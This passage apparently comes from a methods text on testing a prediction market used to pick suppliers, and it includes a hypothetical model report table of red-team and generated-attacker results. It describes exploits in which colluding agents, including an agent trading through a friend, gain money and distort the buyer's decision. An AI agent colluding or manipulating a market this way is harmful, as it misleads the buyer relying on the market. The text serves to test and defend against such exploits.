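The buyer should also watch for conditions that the tests rarely covered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing method from situations that never appeared in a sample to those that appeared too rarely to give reliable results. She could sort live markets by the number of traders and the gap between forecasts, and make the decision herself when the tests included too few similar cases.

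The rules for suspension need testing too. If a suspension voids open trades, a trader who expects to lose money has a reason to cause one. It is safer to stop new trades, settle existing ones under the published rules, and withhold payment only from trades under investigation. The buyer also needs another way to choose a supplier during the suspension.

### A model report for the supplier market

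In this example, the numbers of attackers, finds and planted or held-back exploits are hypothetical. The dollar gains and the 0.40 decision losses follow from the payment formula and the true chances of 0.7 and 0.2.

| Item | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | b = $1,000; anyone may trade; B's agents earn $500 each if B wins | b = $100; nobody who gains from the choice may trade; agents earn at most $150 |
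| Searches run | 300 generated attackers; grid and gradient searches; two red teams | All repeated, plus every saved exploit; generated attackers have no outside stake |
| Attackers gaining over $50 | 21 of 300 | 0 of 300, for an upper bound of about 1% |
| Exploits found by the red teams | 12 and 10, with six in common; about 20 estimated in all | 2 and 1, with one in common; too few for a useful estimate |
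| Largest gain found | $535, by two agents together | $17, by two colluding forecasters |
| Decision loss from that exploit | 0.40 | None in the cases tested |
| Recall on planted exploits | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 (95% interval 68% to 99%) |
| Held-back exploits blocked | Not yet used | 9 of 10; an agent trading through a friend still succeeds |
| Remaining doubts | Many known exploits still work | The agent's friend can gain about $93 and cause a decision loss of 0.40; the tests didn't cover false delivery records |
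| Permitted use | None | Up to five open purchases between vetted suppliers; late delivery may cost at most $1,500 each; staff inspect every delivery |
| Suspension | Not applicable | Any hidden stake, payment error, altered record or overridden draw; four late deliveries out of five |
| Approval | Refused | Purchasing director, for six months or until the rules, code or traders' AI models change |

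The repaired market meets the tolerances only if the ban on people with a stake works. An agent's friend would exceed both the $50 limit on gains and the 0.02 limit on decision loss, and none of the 300 clean runs included one. The purchasing director can still approve the trial, because even if all five purchases went as badly as possible, they would cost $13,520, and she can bear $15,000. She would not have that reason to approve 50 purchases at once, even if the tester ran another 3,000 attackers and they all failed.
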